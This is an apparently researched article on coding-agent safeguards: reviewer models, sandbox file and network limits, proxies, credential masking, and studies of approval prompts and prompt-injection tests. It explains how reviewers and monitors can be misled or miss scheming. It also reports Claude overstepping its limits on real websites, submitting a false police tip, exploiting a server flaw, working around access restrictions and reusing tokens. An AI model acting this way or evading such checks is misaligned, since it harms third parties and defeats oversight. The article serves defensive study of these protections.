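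When Trębacz and colleagues described Auto-review in April 2026, it used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. In their tests, more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and the user's intentions, so a stronger reviewer would probably make fewer mistakes. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already replaced the name `gpt-5.4` with `codex-auto-review` in Codex's code. The new name doesn't identify the underlying model, which may have changed since.

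Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the default for all interactive sessions in a terminal or Visual Studio Code, starting with Claude Code 2.1.283. Users and administrators can still set another default. Some scripted sessions, such as those run through another company's cloud platform, start in Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most actions. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the same three plans.

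Auto-review is off by default in Codex, but by the end of April it accounted for most of the Codex desktop app's token use inside OpenAI.

### What the makers don't guarantee

OpenAI says Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee". Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, using both human testers and automated attackers. They are fixing these cases but don't expect any reviewer of this kind to offer firm guarantees.

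Trębacz and colleagues also say that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. Such a model could write an escalation request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions. They recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's reasoning.

Auto mode has a similar weakness. According to Anthropic, its reviewer can stop a model that hides its reasoning if the resulting action breaks a block rule. But if each action looks harmless, only the model's reasoning might reveal the problem, and the reviewer never receives that reasoning.

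Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends it for tasks whose general direction the user trusts. For high-stakes changes to production systems, it still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves.

Even a clear instruction from the user can be lost in a long conversation. The reviewer rereads the conversation for each decision, but when the conversation gets too long, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, which may leave out an instruction such as "don't push". The reviewer would then have no record of the restriction. Anthropic therefore tells users who need a firm limit to write a deny rule.

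## Limiting network access and protecting credentials

Many of the dangerous actions in Anthropic's internal log affected a server, a cluster or a website, where limits on file access have no effect. The makers of coding agents disagree about how much network access an agent's commands should have. Codex keeps commands offline unless the user changes that setting. Claude Code's sandbox allows connections to a list of hosts, which are computers a program contacts by name, such as `github.com`. If the sandbox is off and auto mode is on, a command can connect anywhere once it starts, so the reviewer model has to judge whether the command is safe before it runs.

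An offline command can't leak data over the network, whatever code it runs, but it also can't download a package or test the project against a live service. A list of allowed hosts makes this work possible, but protects data only if every listed host can safely receive it. Reviewing each action individually gives the agent the most freedom, but one mistaken approval can irreversibly leak a password.

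### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic argues that neither kind of limit works without the other, though they fail in different ways.

A network limit is unreliable without file limits, because an agent with full write access can remove it. Anthropic warns that if a user turns off Claude Code's file limits but keeps its network limits, a sandboxed command can edit startup files or Claude Code's settings to widen its own access later.

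A file limit still works without a network limit, but a command can then send out anything it's allowed to read. Suppose a developer turns on the network in Codex's workspace-write mode and keeps the default file limits. The malicious `npm test` from the earlier example still can't change `~/.zshrc`, but it can read `~/.aws/credentials` and send the keys to any server. Blocking access to the keys wouldn't protect the project's source code, which the tests need to read and which may also be confidential.

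### From a command to the host check

Suppose Claude Code is in Manual mode with its sandbox on, and the agent runs `npm install`, which downloads the project's packages from `registry.npmjs.org`. According to Anthropic, the connection goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code runs an egress proxy on the developer's computer, outside the sandbox. It gives the command environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which contain the proxy's address.
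2. npm reads the variable and asks the proxy for a connection to `registry.npmjs.org`. It has no direct route. On Linux, a relay program carries the request out of the command's network namespace, and on macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.
3. The proxy compares the hostname with the allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty, so npm waits while Claude Code asks the user. The user can allow the host for the rest of the session or save it for later sessions too.
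4. The proxy looks up the host's numerical address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to the developer's own computer or to certain other local addresses. One of these is the address where programs on a cloud server can request information about that server, often including credentials.
5. The proxy connects to the registry and passes the encrypted data in both directions.

In auto mode, Claude includes a list of hosts in the tool call, and the reviewer model assesses them together with the command. The reviewer's approval opens those hosts for that command only, whereas a user's approval lasts at least for the session. If the command tries another host, the proxy blocks the connection, and Claude has to run the command again with that host on the list. The reviewer still has to predict what the command will send.

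In the mode that skips permission prompts, the proxy allows every host that the user or an administrator hasn't denied, unless one of them has made the list of allowed domains strict. A developer who turns on the sandbox because it seems safe to skip prompts inside it might then have working file limits but almost no network limits.

### Programs that ignore the proxy

The proxy variables only work for programs written to use them, such as `curl`, npm and git over HTTPS. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers open their own connections instead, and these fail in Claude Code's sandbox even if the host is on the allowed list. Anything that uses UDP also fails.

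The error messages can be confusing. A program that uses the proxy to contact a forbidden host gets a 403 error. A program that ignores the proxy gets an error such as "Network is unreachable" on Linux, as if the whole computer were offline. Adding the host to the list of allowed hosts doesn't fix the second error, because the program still isn't using the proxy.

Codex cloud also routes outgoing traffic through a proxy, and users have run into the same problem. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user's tests couldn't reach an outside service. Another user replied that requests from Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, had to use the `HTTP_PROXY` variable, and suggested that OpenAI document this.

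If a program can't use the proxy, Anthropic suggests running it outside Claude Code's sandbox, with a rule that makes Claude Code ask the user each time. This removes the program's file restrictions as well as its network restrictions, even though it needed only one more connection. If the program is a script in the workspace, the agent can edit it before it runs, so the user has to review it before approving each run.

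### What a hostname leaves out

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses. Claude Code's proxy checks which host a command requests but doesn't decrypt the connection by default, so it can't distinguish between downloading a library from GitHub and uploading a company's source code to a stranger's GitHub account.

Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let an attacker take data out of the sandbox. It adds that code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts that aren't on the allowlist, because the proxy relies on the hostname the program supplies.

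Long host lists make this worse. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset list for Codex cloud, "Common dependencies", that includes `github.com`, `gitlab.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com` as well as package registries. Willison considers OpenAI's approach sensible because access is off by default and users who turn it on can restrict it to a list, but he notes that the preset has 71 entries.

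OpenAI illustrates the risk with a user who asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub. The report contains a command that supposedly reproduces the bug but also sends the project's latest commit to an outside website. Codex runs the command and leaks the commit.

The Common dependencies list would block this upload, because the website isn't on it. Codex cloud can also restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the HTTP methods meant for retrieving information. This would stop the upload too, because the command uses POST, a method for sending data. However, an attacker might still be able to use a site on the list, and even a GET request can carry some data in its URL.

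TLS inspection can give a more precise check, because the proxy decrypts each request and examines it before encrypting it again and sending it to the server. Claude Code has an experimental setting that makes its proxy decrypt traffic, but the proxy uses this to insert credentials and doesn't filter the contents.

An organisation that wants to filter them has to run its own proxy and make the programs in the sandbox trust that proxy's certificate. Claude Code's host lists, approval prompts and check for local addresses then stop applying to traffic sent through that proxy, so the organisation has to rebuild those protections there.

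### Codex's default and its optional proxy

Codex avoids most of these questions by keeping commands offline. A user who needs the network has two separate settings to consider, as OpenAI described them in May 2026:

| Network access | Proxy | What a command can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Off (default) | On or off | Nothing |
| On | Off (default) | Any host, directly |
| On | On | Only the destinations that the user's policy allows |

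A user can easily choose the middle row by accident. If a user turns on network access to install one package and doesn't know about the proxy, this removes the network limit completely. If the user also turns on the proxy, it blocks all outside hosts until the user allows some. A rule that denies a host overrides any rule that allows it.

Before Codex's proxy allows a hostname, it looks up the name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. It blocks the connection if the lookup fails or takes too long, or if the name leads to an address that isn't public. Without the address check, an attacker could register a harmless-looking name that leads to a machine inside the developer's office.

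OpenAI calls this check "best-effort" because the address a domain name resolves to can change between the check and the connection. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the domain's owner first gives a public address and then a private one. To rule this out, Codex would have to connect to the exact address it checked. OpenAI says the current check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and advises users to add lower-level network controls if they expect such attacks.

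Codex is stricter than Claude Code about private networks. If a company's package registry is on its internal network, a Claude Code user can reach it by allowing its hostname. Codex blocks the hostname even if it is on the allowlist, because it resolves to a private address. The user has to add the exact address or allow local and private destinations more widely, which also opens other internal services to the agent.

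Codex's offline restriction applies only to the commands it runs. Codex can still search the web through a separate tool, which by default returns results from an index OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to plant instructions in a page and have Codex read them immediately, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages also runs outside its sandbox, so the sandbox's host list doesn't limit it.

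### Denying access to a credential

Limiting an agent to approved hosts doesn't fully protect credentials. An attacker may be able to receive a stolen token through an approved host, and a hijacked agent can misuse the token on the service it belongs to. The simplest protection is to keep commands from reading the token.

Claude Code users can list credential files and environment variables that sandboxed commands should not access. A sandboxed command gets an error if it tries to read a listed file, and Claude Code removes the listed variables before the command starts. Any settings file can add entries to the list, but none can remove entries that another file added, so a downloaded project's settings cannot weaken the protection.

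These entries apply only to sandboxed commands. They don't restrict Claude's file-reading tool, which follows permission rules. If the user turns off the sandbox's file limits, commands can read the listed files again, but the variables stay hidden.

Denying the sandbox access to a credential also blocks the credential's legitimate uses. For example, without the token for a private package registry, `npm install` can't download packages from that registry inside the sandbox.

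### Showing the command a placeholder

Masking lets a command use a credential without receiving its real value. Claude Code gives the command a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real value in requests to approved hosts.

Suppose a developer's `GH_TOKEN` variable contains the invented token `real-token-4821`. The developer masks it and specifies that only `api.github.com` may receive the real value. The allowed domains are `api.github.com` and `registry.npmjs.org`. When the agent runs a script that lists the project's open pull requests:

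1. Claude Code starts the script with `GH_TOKEN` set to a placeholder, such as `placeholder-73af`.
2. The script sends a request to `api.github.com` with `placeholder-73af` as its token.
3. The proxy checks that the host is allowed and decrypts the request. It finds the placeholder and checks that this host may receive the real token.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with `real-token-4821`, encrypts the request again and sends it. GitHub accepts the token and returns the list.

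If a malicious package in the same script tried to steal the token, the result would depend on where it sent the value:

| What the package does with `GH_TOKEN` | Result |
|---|---|
| Sends it to an attacker's server | The proxy refuses the connection, unless someone approves the host |
| Sends it to `registry.npmjs.org` | The registry receives only `placeholder-73af` |
| Prints it in the script's output | The model receives only `placeholder-73af` |
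| Uses it to change the project through `api.github.com` | The proxy inserts the real token, and the change succeeds if the token permits it |

The last row shows the main weakness. Masking protects a token against theft, but code in the sandbox can still use the token for anything it permits on the approved host. The developer therefore also needs a token with narrow permissions.

If the developer doesn't specify which hosts may receive a token, the proxy inserts the real token in requests to every allowed domain. Claude Code ignores masking rules in a project's settings files, because an attacker could use one to send the user's real credential to a host of their choice.

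Masking requires the experimental setting for decrypting traffic. Without it, the placeholder reaches GitHub unchanged and the login fails, but the real token stays safe. A more dangerous mistake is possible on Linux, where a user can mask just the part of a credential file that matches a pattern. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the whole file readable. On macOS, Claude Code can mask variables but not files, so when file limits are on, it blocks access to the file instead.

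Replacing the credential isn't enough for some services. A request to Amazon's cloud contains a signature calculated from the secret key and the request's contents, so the proxy has to recalculate the signature with the real key. It can't do this for some requests, including streaming uploads, so those requests fail.

### Keeping the secret outside

Claude Code on the web keeps the user's GitHub token out of the virtual machine. When the agent runs `git push`, git uses a limited credential made for that purpose to log in to a proxy outside the machine. The proxy checks this credential and the git operation, including whether the push goes to the session's configured branch. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

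Anthropic built this proxy for git, so it can do more than mask a token. Masking a token still lets malicious code use all its permissions on GitHub, while the git proxy can block a push to the main branch even if the token would allow it. But the proxy can't evaluate the code in a permitted push, and another service would need a proxy that can parse its requests.

OpenAI similarly advises developers who provide their own environments for its agents to keep credentials for other companies' services outside those environments. It recommends that a broker, a program that holds the credentials, add them to approved requests. The environment still needs one key to connect to OpenAI. Code written by the agent can read that key, so OpenAI allows the key to be used only for connecting environments.

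Codex cloud makes secrets available only during set-up, when the set-up script may need them to download private packages. It removes them before the agent starts, so a prompt injection can't make the agent reveal them.

The set-up phase remains exposed because it combines secrets with unrestricted internet access. A malicious package that runs code during installation could steal a secret before the agent starts. Users can also defeat the protection by storing a token as an ordinary environment variable. According to *Codex Cloud Environments* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex removes only values saved as secrets, so ordinary variables stay visible to the agent for the whole task.

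Removing secrets works for tasks that need them only during installation. If the project's tests log in to a service, the agent can't run them without a credential, so the user has to either expose one or have a person run the tests.

### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic reported unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The company grouped them into four categories:

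- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have.
- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- Claude used services that shorten web addresses to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company considered the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

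In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), this happened on July 18, when the model had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a police tip form, and Claude filled it in as though it might have seen someone near the scene.

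Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

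Allowing only a short list of hosts would have prevented the tip, but it would also have made the task impossible, because the task required random pages. Allowing only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests would probably have worked better, since Claude could still have read the pages and such forms usually send their contents by POST, which would have been blocked.

Protecting the developer's own credentials wouldn't have covered all of these cases either. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Claude reused access tokens. An agent on the open web can find other people's credentials, and neither denial nor masking limits how it uses them.

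Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". When agents have broad access, safety depends on someone noticing a bad action in time, and in the Philadelphia case noticing took about two months. These incidents occurred in tests and internal use, so they don't show how often such actions occur in ordinary coding work.

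An offline setting also has to work as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access to the real internet. Anthropic's first search for affected runs missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access.

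Developers can check their own settings. The `codex sandbox` command runs any program under Codex's sandbox so the user can see what fails. Claude Code users have to ask Claude to run the test command, because a command they type themselves usually runs outside the sandbox.

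## Do people or models catch dangerous commands?

When neither the sandbox nor a permission rule settles whether a command may run, a user or a reviewer model has to decide. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March 2026. It suspects that many users click through without reading. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

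An overall approval rate doesn't show how people respond to the few dangerous prompts, which is what matters here. Even careful users would have a high approval rate, because most commands are harmless. If one prompt in a thousand concerned a dangerous command, a user who judged every prompt correctly would approve 99.9% of them. Users may also reject a safe plan because they want a different design, so the comparison with plans doesn't settle whether they are careless about commands.

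### How developers deal with prompts

Developers' settings are better evidence that many commands get no human review. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. Also, 62% had at some point turned off all approval prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with approval prompts off.

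OpenAI's published evidence is less precise. It includes the broad `python` rules among its own staff and reports of damage. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who investigated a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted users' files. Most commonly, the user had turned on full access, so neither a sandbox nor a reviewer model could block the deletion.

Some developers say they save their attention for risky requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could give more than one answer). However, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they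 had become less careful over time.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were about as likely to approve actions without close review as those who didn't (61% against 67%). Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents.

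Both surveys rely on self-reports. People also supervise agents in ways other than answering prompts. In the second survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and step in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. According to Wu, Wermke and colleagues, experienced users also interrupt the agent more. Watching works well when an agent is heading in the wrong direction, but a deletion may finish before anyone can interrupt it.

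Reading an approval prompt carefully may not help if it doesn't show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the user approved a command whose effects the prompt didn't reveal, such as `python3 setup.py`. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they don't show how often prompts prevented it.

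### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

To measure how people respond to dangerous prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands:

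| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone, because the testers rarely caught what it missed.

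The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The study probably understates how well people catch dangerous commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they wouldn't have lost anything if a command deleted something, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favors a model that reads every one, whereas in real incidents the danger often depends on what the user meant. A reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the model blocked.

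Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to justify making auto mode the default. Willison accepts that constant prompts don't make people safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

People were much more alert in one independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which tested 113 people without a professional software background on everyday tasks such as email and purchases. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. People who decided on each action individually blocked about 60% of those 7. In a second group, where a model reviewed the actions, about 54% were blocked. A third group set rules in advance and blocked only about 40%, mostly because they chose "ask" for 114 of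 their 140 rules and then approved the actions when asked.

Yan's participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers because they saw only 18 actions and had just practised on examples. They should have refused more than a third of the actions, and they didn't have to read any shell commands. People seem to catch far more when prompts are few, readable and often worth refusing, but a coding agent's prompts are usually none of these.

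### Real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

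These sessions are closer to ordinary work than those in the tester study, but users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so those in auto mode may have had different tasks or habits. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the rate of serious harm would look lower there even if auto mode had prevented nothing.

Anthropic also points to the three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company, including the attempt to delete training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. These examples are good evidence that the reviewer can prevent serious damage, but Anthropic selected them, so they can't show how often it fails.

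### Auto mode's error rates

A check can fail in two ways. Its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, it published both rates for the reviewer's quick first stage alone and for the two stages together:

| Dataset | What Anthropic measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
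|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On the real tool calls, the second stage reduces mistaken blocks from about 850 to 40. It also roughly triples the share of dangerous actions that get through.

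Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from actions Claude really tried to take. But the sample was only 52 actions, with 9 misses, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The true rate could plausibly be half the published one or nearly twice it.

The interval doesn't account for how Anthropic found the 52 actions. They came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a reviewer model might also be more likely to miss. The figures are also for the original reviewer model, which Anthropic has since replaced.

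A hypothetical example shows what these rates would mean in use. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. With a false-negative rate of 17% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the average result would be:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous actions | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 9,990 harmless actions | 40 | 9,950 |

Between one and two dangerous actions would run, with a confidence interval from about one to about three. About one refusal in six would concern a dangerous action. If just one of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, that share would fall to about one in 50.

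Refusals are weak evidence that a reviewer is preventing harm. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work", but if dangerous actions are rare, most of those refusals may have blocked harmless ones.

In March, Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who approve every action carefully. Anthropic's later study suggests that few people remain that careful for long.

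### Auto-review's error rates

In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 internal actions, Auto-review checked 720 and refused 7. Trębacz and colleagues don't say whether any of the approved actions were harmful or whether all 7 refusals were justified, so the snapshot can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Trębacz and colleagues also ran the reviewer on escalations that users had approved in March 2026, and it approved 99.1% of them. If the users had been right every time, the reviewer's false-positive rate would be 0.9%. But Trębacz and colleagues argue in the same post that tired users approve commands they don't understand, so some of the reviewer's disagreements may have been correct.

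OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure misses, so Trębacz and colleagues used other test sets, some of them synthetic:

| Test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections that try to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| The same, with destructive deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% |
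| The hard version of MonitoringBench, a benchmark for systems that monitor agents | 96.1% |

According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer allowed most of the extra misses in the third row because it judged them not serious enough to refuse, and researchers often agreed. In the MonitoringBench test, a run counts as caught if the reviewer would refuse at least one action in it, even if the refusal comes after the damage.

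Auto-review missed 9.7% of the overeager actions in OpenAI's test, which used invented cases. Auto mode missed 17% in Anthropic's test, which used actions from real sessions. These rates don't show which reviewer is better, because the tests differ and the reviewers check different kinds of action.

### Tests with planted attacks

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one 10 times. In a real setting, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. The success rates were:

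| Agent | Without sandbox or reviewer | With the reviewer on |
|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds. The improvement was much clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, where successful attacks fell from 137 to 42 out of 720 in Auto-review mode. Some of that drop may be due to Codex's sandbox, which Auto-review mode turns on along with the reviewer.

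The comparison between the two companies has limits. The test used an old version of Auto-review, and OpenAI released a new one shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs also supplied its own browser tools, which lacked the safeguards in each company's browser extension. GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable in tasks that used the browser.

Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, rather than designing them to defeat auto mode. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later found an attack that, by his own account, works against auto mode 80% of the time.

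Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and the reviewer's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These figures come from Anthropic, and Apollo's account doesn't include any. Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work. Apollo also sells a monitoring product.

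### Independent tests with vague requests

Researchers without ties to Anthropic or OpenAI have found much higher miss rates, mostly on tasks where the user doesn't say exactly what the agent may touch. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode soon after its launch with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up files or cancelling jobs. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the task allowed.

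Part of the reason was that 36.8% of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. Among the 160 actions it did check, the reviewer still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks were so different from ordinary use.

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the same 128 requests to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files. The agent tries to delete someone else's, and the reviewer approves it.

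Yang and colleagues then added a statement of what the agent was allowed to change, for example only files that belonged to the user and to a particular part of the project. The reviewers judged the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved at first | Permitted actions blocked at first | Out-of-scope actions approved with the scope stated | Permitted actions blocked with the scope stated |
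|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 31% | 20% | 2% |

Readers can't use the table to rank the products, because each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions. Codex's reviewer also had to check commands inside the sandbox, which it doesn't do by default. The decisions also vary between attempts. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted Claude Code's 24 out-of-scope actions under the original requests, its reviewer missed 10 in one round and 16 in another.

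It's debatable how many of the first misses were the reviewers' fault. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of earlier commands. No reviewer could have known these rules, but the user might have. This is the best argument for asking a person, provided the person reads the prompt.

A stronger reviewer model didn't make up for the missing information. With a more powerful model, Codex's reviewer missed 82 of the 84 actions instead of 77. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model declined to answer whenever an action reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats that as a refusal of the action. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

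Stating the scope also helped the agents. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none attempted an out-of-scope action. The statements came from the benchmark's answer key, though, and a real user may not think of every restriction in advance.

Even a reviewer that knows the rules can't judge effects it doesn't see. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a project tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. On 682 more varied tasks, the rates were 14.8% and 19.7%.

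Neither the agent nor the reviewer in these tests was a Claude model, so the results concern auto mode's design more than the product people use. The runs without approval also used a different harness. The choice of agent made a bigger difference than the reviewer. Without approval, another model acting as the agent caused harm in 52.7% of the 682 tasks.

Wu, Chen and colleagues propose Caper, a system that runs each command in a container and then gives a reviewer model a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. If the reviewer rejects the command, Caper restores the container to its previous state.

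When Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer in Claude Code, with the same models, harm on the hidden-tool tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. In Wu, Chen and colleagues' own harness, a reviewer that had the whole conversation blocked 61.8% of harmless copies of the tasks without the report and 1% with it. The report let the reviewer tell harmful tools from harmless ones, which look identical in the text of a command. But Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container, so it has to run commands with the network off or restricted.

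## What sandboxes save, break and leave uncovered

Sandboxes reduce how often a user or reviewer model has to judge a command. They also stop some legitimate tools from working, and each exception a user makes for such a tool removes part of the protection.

### Fewer interruptions

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that Claude Code's new sandbox had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Betts and colleagues at Cursor found that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. When sandboxed agents do stop for approval, they usually need internet access.

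The two figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic counted prompts among its own staff, while Cursor counted how often agents stopped, apparently among its customers. Those customers ran about a third of requests on supported platforms in the sandbox. Neither company says how many sessions it counted, or whether the agents with and without a sandbox were doing similar work. There are also more prompts to remove in a product that shows them often, and Claude Code at the time showed one before most commands.

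Neither figure measures how much harm the sandbox prevented. Turning off approval prompts would reduce them by 100% without preventing any harm. In Claude Code, the reduction also depends on which of two sandbox modes is used. Both have the same file and network limits, but only auto-allow mode runs sandboxed commands without asking.

In an independent test, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compared several agents on 112 small tasks, such as copying or deleting a file. Codex, whose sandbox is on by default, needed 0.4 user decisions per task, and Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default, needed 0.9. Most of the difference came from work inside the project, where Codex needed no decisions and Claude Code needed 0.8. For files elsewhere, Codex needed 0.8 because it had to ask before leaving its sandbox, and Claude Code needed 1.1. Codex also made nearly twice as many tool calls, since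 it often tried a command in the sandbox and then ran it again outside. The two agents used different models, so the sandbox may not explain the whole difference.

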